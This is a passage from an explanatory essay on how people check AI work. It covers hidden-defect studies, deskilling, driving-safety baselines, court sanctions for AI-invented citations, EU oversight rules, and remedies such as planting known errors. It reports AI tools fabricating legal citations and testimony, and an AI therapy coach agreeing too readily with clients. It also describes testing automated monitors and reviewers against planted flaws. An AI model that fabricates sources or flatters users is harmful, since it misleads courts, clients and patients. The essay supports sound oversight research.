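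Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. Participants went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, and the researchers traced where their checks went wrong:

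- In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own work.
- In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In five of those 35 cases they failed to recognise what the evidence meant, and in four more they saw the defect but did not fix it.

The claims office could record that its checker opened every file and still have little idea how many errors she catches. She would find a missing refund only if she thought of refunds, and a missing medical report only if she knew that the file should contain one.

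A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. As an AI improves, more correct outputs come between failures, so this could be one reason detection falls. However, the one-of-11 figure comes from only six people, and whether the hidden defect came before or after the visible failure made no overall difference. Defects were also common in the study, appearing in four of the six tasks.

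Feedback had a more encouraging result. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% after seeing how their programs had done, although some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### How the human comparison could matter

People in these experiments checked poorly even though no one had told them that humans make mistakes too, so the results can't show that comparing AI with humans causes poor checking. Rare errors, a plausible answer on the screen and a passed test may be enough to cause it.

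Signal detection theory suggests how the claims manager's reply could make things worse, though nobody has tested this prediction. The checker's threshold depends on how common errors are and how much she thinks a missed error matters. If the reply convinces her that a missed error matters half as much as she had thought, she should raise her threshold about as far as if errors had become half as common. In the example above, the AI would still get 2% of summaries wrong, but detection would fall from 80% to 69% and undetected errors would rise from 40 to 62.

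In the closest experiment, Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which showed cancer. After each block of images, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. Others read that they were missing only about 16%. Both figures for participants' own miss rates were invented. A third group received no feedback.

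People who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Those who thought they were doing better than most missed no more cancers than the group without feedback, so the flattering comparison did not make them careless. But this feedback was about their own performance, and a checker who hears that the AI is as good as a person may react differently.

### Longer work is harder to judge

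Capable AI systems also produce work that takes longer to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026, measured on new, harder tasks. Time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

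Some work that takes days to produce takes minutes to test, so a time horizon doesn't measure how hard the output is to check. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. But where no quick test exists, a reviewer with half an hour can examine only a small part of work that would have taken a person three days. Suppose the claims AI moves from one-page summaries to 20-page assessments that recommend a payment. If the checker still has ten minutes for each, she could catch a smaller share of the errors, even if she is as attentive as ever and errors are as common as before.

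*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users are more likely to follow an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently. Fluent, confident prose might strengthen this tendency, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested that directly.

### Losing the skill to check

People who stop doing a task may become worse at judging whether it was done well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In interviews before the experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code.

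The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

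A fall of six points is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points), but critics doubt that lost skill explains it. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill.

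Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If dependence on AI were the whole explanation, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the earlier rate without it. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. Doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less actively because they had grown used to prompts. A randomised study that followed doctors for longer could separate these explanations.

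If people's skills decline, the human baseline for judging the AI gets worse. Suppose claims staff got 2% of summaries wrong when they wrote them every day, but would get 4% wrong after two years without practice. An AI with a 3% error rate would have been worse than the staff at first and would now be better, without having improved. Someone comparing the two now would be right that errors would rise if the office switched the AI off tomorrow. But they could miss that the staff used to make fewer errors than the AI does, and that the people now checking it may have lost some of the knowledge they need to catch its mistakes.

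## How law and professional rules set the tolerated level of error

The claims manager decides how many errors to tolerate and which people to compare the AI with, but in some fields the law makes part of that decision. British law will allow a car to drive itself if it is as safe as a careful human driver. Judges punish lawyers who cite invented cases and do not accept the defence that people make mistakes too. Medical negligence law lies in between, because a doctor must take reasonable care but does not have to be right every time.

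### Driving and the choice of human

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

The standard does not apply yet. The government published a draft statement in June 2026 and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The law firm CMS expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027.

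In the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government chose to require equal safety, although the Act allows it to require more. The government argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter one would delay cars that could make roads safer. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver.

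The choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose the people of a city drive 100 million miles and have 400 injury crashes. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover 10 million of those miles and have 160 of the crashes. Sober, attentive drivers who speed or break other traffic rules cover 20 million miles and have 100 crashes. Everyone else covers 70 million miles and has 140. A self-driving car has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles.

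| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | The self-driving car has |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.0 | 38% fewer |
| Sober and attentive driver | 2.7 | 6% fewer |
| Sober, attentive driver who follows the rules | 2.0 | 25% more |

The British draft corresponds to the last row. Under its tenth principle, any comparison with people should use drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. Robotaxi companies usually publish comparisons with the average driver instead.

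The stricter baseline is hard to measure without mileage records for careful drivers. The government also rejected a numerical target because early trials will be too small to show whether a car meets it, and because crashes can be counted only after a car is on the road. It proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as how well a car anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. This approach assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as they do, which only later crash data can test.

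Another approach is to simulate an ideal driver. Researchers at Waymo did this in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), using 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions, while a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger avoided 10.

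The software looks far better than the original drivers, who avoided none of the collisions because the researchers started from fatal crashes. It avoided two more collisions than the modeled ideal driver, a difference that could easily be chance, although it also reduced the risk of serious injury further in every case. The modeled driver entered each situation just as Waymo's car had, so the test can't show whether a careful person would have avoided the danger earlier.

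Waymo has introduced a newer model, developed with TU Delft, as its benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver. When a company builds the benchmark for judging its own cars, a regulator has to check the benchmark as well as the cars.

### Positive risk balance

A related idea, the positive risk balance, is common in German and European debate. In *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister wrote that licensing self-driving systems is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. If the balance is positive, the harm that technology cannot prevent is no reason to keep the cars off the road.

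The commission's position resembles the argument that some harm from AI is acceptable if total harm falls, but it also requires manufacturers to prevent accidents "wherever this is practically possible". A car that crashed half as often as human drivers would still fall short if a cheap sensor could have prevented many of its remaining crashes. The British draft adds that a car should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, such as cyclists, even if total harm falls.

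The idea does not specify which human driving to use as the benchmark. The commission compared the cars with "human driving" in general, while *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines the balance against a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The second comparison is stricter because a modern car protects people better than an old one.

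A single regulation can contain several standards. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that UN and EU rules use a competent, careful driver as the baseline. Germany's implementing regulation allows the ordinary risk of local traffic in one passage and requires more safety than human driving in another. Elsewhere it requires officials to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out danger to people, which no car could satisfy if the rule were taken literally.

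None of these rules relies on a passenger to catch the car's mistakes. Officials test the car before authorising it, and in Britain they must also report on the fleet's safety every year. A UN regulation that could take effect in early 2027 would require manufacturers to present structured evidence that their cars are safe. In driving, then, the comparison with humans has come with more checking. The British government has specified in advance which human the car is compared with and what limit it must meet, and someone other than the manufacturer decides whether it does. The claims manager has not specified a human, set a limit or had anyone independent check the AI against one.

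The comparison may not be the best way to win public support. According to the British draft, research by the consultancy DG Cities found that messages about the cars' safety features worked better than messages about human error.

### Courts and invented citations

Courts take a different approach to lawyers who cite nonexistent cases. In the best-known ruling, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his ruling: "A fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel objected that the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's output and had stood by the cases after the court questioned them, but he did not object to lawyers using AI. He imposed a $5,000 penalty.

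An English case shows why it makes little difference whether a person or an AI invented a citation. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister cited five cases that did not exist and denied having used AI to find them. The High Court considered two explanations, that she had deliberately included fake cases or that she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would have been serious enough for contempt proceedings, so the judges didn't need to establish which was right. They decided not to start proceedings and referred her to her regulator.

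Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, whether it came from an AI, a trainee or their own memory. A partner who files a brief containing a case invented by a trainee can't defend it by showing that trainees rarely invent cases. The duty therefore applies regardless of how AI error rates compare with human ones.

This strictness makes sense because looking up a case takes minutes and should reveal almost every case that doesn't exist, while an undetected fake can mislead a judge and make a client lose the case. Judges do distinguish an honest mistake in a real citation from an invented case, as the judge in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic did.

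Recent penalties vary widely. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over invented legal authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert told Law Times (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026) was the highest such figure in Canada. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

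A duty to check work doesn't ensure that people check it well. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. The cases were real, so finding the errors required reading them, not just looking them up by name.

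### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). It had listed 979 on 1 March.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

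The increase doesn't show that lawyers check less than they used to, because more people now use AI for legal work, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves and have no professional licence to lose. Charlotin mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Without knowing how many filings used AI, nobody can turn these counts into an error rate or tell how well the penalties work.

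Some courts now have explicit rules about checking citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a US state court rule that requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist. It also cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools, which search real documents before they answer, still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. Those tools may have improved since, but lawyers who use them still have to check the citations.

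### Haber's ripple effect

Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues that sanctions come too late. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026), he describes how one professional's AI error can spread. A lawyer files a brief with an invented case, a colleague copies the passage from the firm's old briefs, and a judge relies on it. Each reuse makes the case look more legitimate. Haber expects errors to spread the same way in government reports, academic papers and medical guidance, and argues that regulators should interrupt the spread as well as punish the first mistake.

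His examples show that errors get into published work. A White House health commission published a report in May 2025 with sources that an AI had probably made up, and officials first dismissed them as "formatting issues". The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted an article with 18 references that nobody could verify. But in most of his examples, someone found the error. The closest he comes to showing an error spread is a set of AI-written finance articles with mathematical mistakes, which the news site CNET published and its sister site Bankrate also carried.

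Other cases support Haber better. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist. Later that year, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors and acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft them. So invented material can pass from a lawyer or a clerk into a court's decision. Whether it often spreads further is unknown, and Haber mostly uses "may" and "could" when he describes the spread. To measure it, researchers would have to follow a sample of invented citations and count how many later documents repeat them.

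People's citation errors also spread by copying. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) traced misprints that scientists had copied from each other's reference lists, and estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. AI can add many more errors to this process, and it can invent a whole source, which is a more serious error than a tired scientist's wrong page number.

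Two of Haber's other claims are too strong. He writes that hallucinations become more frequent as models improve, but he relies on a May 2025 newspaper report about the models of that time. He also argues that professional liability rules presume intentional misconduct, but negligence law doesn't require intent, and the Delaware judge found a breach by a lawyer who had merely received a bad brief too late. Haber is more convincing when he argues that polished errors are harder to notice. Sanctions depend on someone noticing the error. An opponent in court has a strong reason to look for errors, but a government report or a claims summary may have no reader who does.

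### Doctors, juries and AI

In most countries, a patient who claims negligence must show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided, so a mistake alone is not enough. Negligence law therefore already holds doctors to a human standard, but it compares their conduct rather than their error rates. What counts as reasonable is harder to determine when an AI has given an opinion.

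Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some were told that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that an AI had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed.

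| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were clearly more likely to blame the radiologist when an AI had caught the problem the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they were at most slightly less likely to blame the radiologist, and that small difference could be chance. Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong, particularly in the brain bleed case.

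This gives doctors a reason to defer to an AI's alarms. For the brain bleed, overriding a correct alarm raised the chance of losing the lawsuit from 56% to 73%, a relative increase of about 30%. Suppose a radiologist cares only about the cost of lawsuits, and the AI changes neither how often patients sue nor what they win. The minimum chance of a real bleed that would lead her to follow up an alarm should then fall by about a quarter. The result may be defensive scans for patients who don't need them. The jurors gave her no matching reason to check less when the AI finds nothing.

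Doctors who choose a treatment face slightly different pressures. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either standard or unusual treatment. In each case, the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. But when it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

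Legal doctrine can also lead to too little reliance on AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which would lose the benefit of AI when it is right and standard care is wrong.

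Neither experiment reproduced a trial. Participants read short scenarios alone, without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors. Many real claims also never reach a jury. Participants didn't learn how often human doctors miss the same problem, so the experiments don't show whether comparing the AI with human doctors would protect a doctor who had trusted it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

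The EU's AI Act takes a more general approach. For high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
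- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

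The Act requires providers to declare an AI's accuracy and reduce its risks to an acceptable level, but it sets no general standard based on human performance. An AI that makes fewer errors than people therefore still needs an overseer, although how much oversight it needs depends on the risk.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Nobody can yet observe how Article 14 affects checking. Awareness of automation bias alone may not help much, since doctors with AI training still did worse when some of a model's advice was wrong.

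### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject, and can blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

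This could happen at the claims office. If head office worries about missing medical reports, the manager can truthfully answer that a human reviewer approves every summary, even if that reviewer catches none of the missing reports.

Defenders of oversight reply that bad oversight is a reason to improve it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 and the duties of organisations that use AI cover much of the first two requirements. People can also oversee AI well, as the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial did.

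The reply is correct but doesn't answer Green's main point. The Swedish researchers measured what the whole arrangement achieved, while an organisation could follow the steps in Article 14 without measuring how many errors its overseers catch. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. He doesn't propose removing people and letting the algorithm run on its own. The claims office could plant errors to produce evidence of whether its oversight works.

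### Who bears the cost

British law on self-driving cars treats whether an error is acceptable and who pays for it as separate questions. Drivers will not be responsible for how a car behaves while it drives itself, according to the law firm Ashfords. If the car injures someone, its insurer must generally compensate them under a 2018 Act, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the car drove worse than a careful driver would. The German commission likewise concluded that accountability shifts from motorists to manufacturers, operators and public authorities.

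Lawyers are the first to be penalized for AI errors in court, but their clients can suffer too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's invented citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered them. Ending a case this way can leave the client with the loss. People without lawyers bear all the consequences themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, called it "a scandal" that AI tools had failed so many people who could not afford a lawyer. In these cases, courts sanctioned the people who filed the documents, not the companies whose AI invented the material. Those companies already tell users to check the output.

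If a jury decides that a doctor took reasonable care, the patient usually receives nothing from the doctor, however serious the injury, and may have to bear the cost. Some countries, such as New Zealand, compensate injured patients without requiring proof of fault.

AI providers may soon bear more of the cost of errors in Europe. A revised EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People won't have to prove negligence to claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help an insurance claimant who receives too little because an AI left out a medical report.

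How much an organisation checks also depends on who pays for its errors. In the claims office, each £4 check prevents £8 of harm on average. If claimants bear £450 of each £500 loss because they never discover the error, a check saves the office only 80p, so it has no financial reason to check. Checking would pay for itself only if complaints, courts or regulators made the office bear more than £250 of each loss.

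## Ways to keep checking effective

Even an organisation that pays for all its errors needs to know how many get past its checks and how to stop them. The remedies target different steps in the process suspected of causing overreliance. Airports have used one for years, while others are still only proposals.

### Fix the limit before the results arrive

A written limit addresses the third link, in which an organisation loosens its standard. The claims office would set a maximum number of undetected errors, such as 60 a month, and compare every audit with that number instead of with the last audit. If it had set a limit of 12 missing medical reports, it would have had to act at the third audit, which found 14, instead of letting the number rise from ten to 21 in a year.

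The limit should apply to undetected errors or to the detection rate, not just to the AI's error rate. It should also allow for random variation. If an average of 40 independent errors go undetected each month, the count will pass a limit of 45 about one month in five, with no change in the average. It will almost never pass a limit of 60 by chance, but errors could then rise by half before anyone has to act.

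US rules for nuclear reactor operators set a fixed minimum of this kind. According to Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, even when the quarter is quiet. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming.

There is little direct evidence that fixed limits prevent drift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists "pre-defined performance thresholds" among the benchmarks overseers should use, but it proposes a framework and does not test it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but does not set a minimum detection rate.

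A fixed minimum can also cost more than an organisation would choose to spend. Gan and Gan simulated organisations whose staff look for errors with help from an automated checker that sometimes fails. The organisation with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. Its staff's skills added little during that time, so it let them lapse, and it caught only 21.5% of errors when the checker first failed. Requiring it to keep enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure raised its costs by about 15%. Organisations with weaker checkers had already kept enough skill to meet the requirement at no extra cost.

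In the same model, when a middling checker first failed, an organisation that bore all the harm from errors caught 50% of them, while one that bore only 30% of the harm caught 23%. These figures come from a simulation, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show how large it is in practice.

### Plant known errors

Deliberately planting errors in the AI's work addresses the fourth link, because it measures how many errors checkers catch. It also corrects the office's misleading records, which make the AI look better when checkers miss more of its errors.

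Suppose the office plants 50 wrong summaries in a month and the checker catches 30. Her estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. If she also catches 120 real errors that month, the office can estimate that the AI made 200 (120 ÷ 0.6) and that 80 got through. Given the margin, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 40 to 140.

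| Planted errors, 60% caught | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 370 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

The office would need about 80 planted errors before a drop and 80 after it to have a good chance of noticing that its detection rate had fallen from 80% to 60%. If the rate had fallen only to 70%, it would need about 290 each time.

Planting 370 errors in one month would nearly triple the number of errors the checker sees. People find more errors when errors are common, so her detection rate that month would be higher than usual. Planting 50 a month for seven or eight months would distort the measured rate less, though it would be an average over that period.

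*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends planting an error by taking a verified case and changing exactly one fact, because a change in tone or length would make the result hard to interpret. Lavinda designed the method to test an AI's judgement of chemistry results, but it also works for testing human checkers. The office could take a summary that someone has verified against the file and change the date of injury, or delete a medical report.

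The test also needs correct summaries, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases give a fairly rough measure of someone's ability to tell them apart. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 makes the measure about a third more precise.

Airports already combine planted errors with a limit set in advance. Their X-ray machines insert fake images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, then show the screener whether she has spotted a fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

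The 88% probably overstates how well screeners would catch real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners considered about 34% unrealistic in some way. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one. The screeners found 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags. A claims checker might likewise learn to recognise the office's planted errors, especially if the same person writes them all.

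Planting errors can also make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which students searched displays for rare letters. Researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets with these extra displays and 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not increase.

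In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. If an office planted only wrong dates, its checker might therefore get better at catching wrong dates without getting better at noticing missing medical reports. Real targets appeared in at least 10% of displays in these experiments, so the benefit of planting targets may differ when errors are as rare as 1 or 2%.

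*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same test for companies that use AI agents to do AI research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a code change, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have already tested some companies' automated monitors this way. According to the paper, no company has run or published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

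Reading 50 planted summaries a month at £4 each would cost the claims office £200, plus the time needed to write them. Someone must also keep a list of them and remove any that checkers miss, before a claimant is underpaid.

### Ask for a judgement before showing the AI's answer

Another way to address the fourth link is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two, and a plausible suggestion from the AI can't shape their first impression.

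In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of when doctors consult an AI, in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4, now an old model. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first. Others worked through each written case alone, then consulted the AI and revised their answers.

Doctors who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but the three-point difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, this group scored 8.9 points higher than the other, which was significant.

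This is evidence against judging first as a general way to improve accuracy, but weaker evidence about catching an AI's mistakes. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group of doctors, so agreeing with it usually helped, and an average score is a poor measure of how doctors did when the AI was wrong. A fair test of independent judgement would also have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI, because that answer seems to have influenced the AI's.

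Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be chance. Six of the 43 doctors assigned to judge first did not always follow the procedure, and some gave the AI the case without their own answers. Without those six, the average was 723 seconds, and the difference of about a minute and a half was statistically significant. Nearly all doctors in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work (95% of those assigned to judge first and 96% of the others).

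Other research on making people think before they accept an AI's answer has had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it cites another study, of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often considered the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Paying people for accuracy might make the effort more acceptable. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, such payment led people to ask for AI advice less often.

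In a stricter version, called a "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects an AI's advice, on ten datasets that included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. The tree was more accurate on all ten. Berger's explanation is that people aren't good enough at telling good AI advice from bad.

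*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the method can also need fewer human judgements than a majority vote among people. If the person and the AI each get 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and their errors are independent, they disagree in about 4% of cases, so 100 decisions need about 104 human judgements. The method can't catch an error that both make. It also suits decisions better than documents, because two correct summaries rarely match word for word.

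The claims checker could instead note the date of injury and the number of medical reports from the file before she opens the AI's summary. If this made each £4 check 15% more expensive, checking 10,000 summaries a month would cost an extra £6,000. At £500 an error, she would cover that cost by catching 12 more of the 200 errors, which would raise her detection rate by six percentage points.

### Check selected cases closely

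An office that can't read everything carefully can choose what to read. Selective review also acts on the fourth link by directing the checker's attention to where errors are most likely.

Suppose the claims checker has time to read a quarter of the summaries properly, and catches 80% of the errors in those she reads. If she picks that quarter at random, 160 errors will again get through. If software can pick a quarter that contains 60% of the errors, she will catch 48% of all errors and 104 will get through. If she had time to read every summary properly, only 40 would get through.

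Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe selective review on a large scale. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach that clients can use between sessions. Over ten months it held about 350,000 conversations, with three layers of oversight:

- Before release, clinicians set the coach's boundaries and tested it on simulated clients.
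- During each conversation, a second AI watches for signs of danger. It can pause the conversation, show crisis resources and alert the client's therapist.
- Afterwards, another AI scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection.

The clinicians give priority to safety alerts and read more of the conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of the rest.

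Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the AI had flagged as in those it had not. They also found two faults in the system. The coach was agreeing too readily with clients' complaints about other people, partly because it kept too much of the earlier conversation in memory, so the company shortened that memory. The safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted its threshold.

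Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They argue that reading every conversation would exhaust clinicians' attention, but they did not compare their arrangement with full review. Even with a fourfold difference, the AI could still have missed most of the poor conversations. If it flagged 10% of conversations, and these were four times as likely to be poor as the rest, it would have missed 69% of the poor ones. The random sample is therefore essential, because only it can reveal poor conversations that the AI did not flag.

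How well a system's errors can be singled out may matter more than how many it makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The two would have looked equal in the claims manager's comparison, although the first needed about a third more human review.

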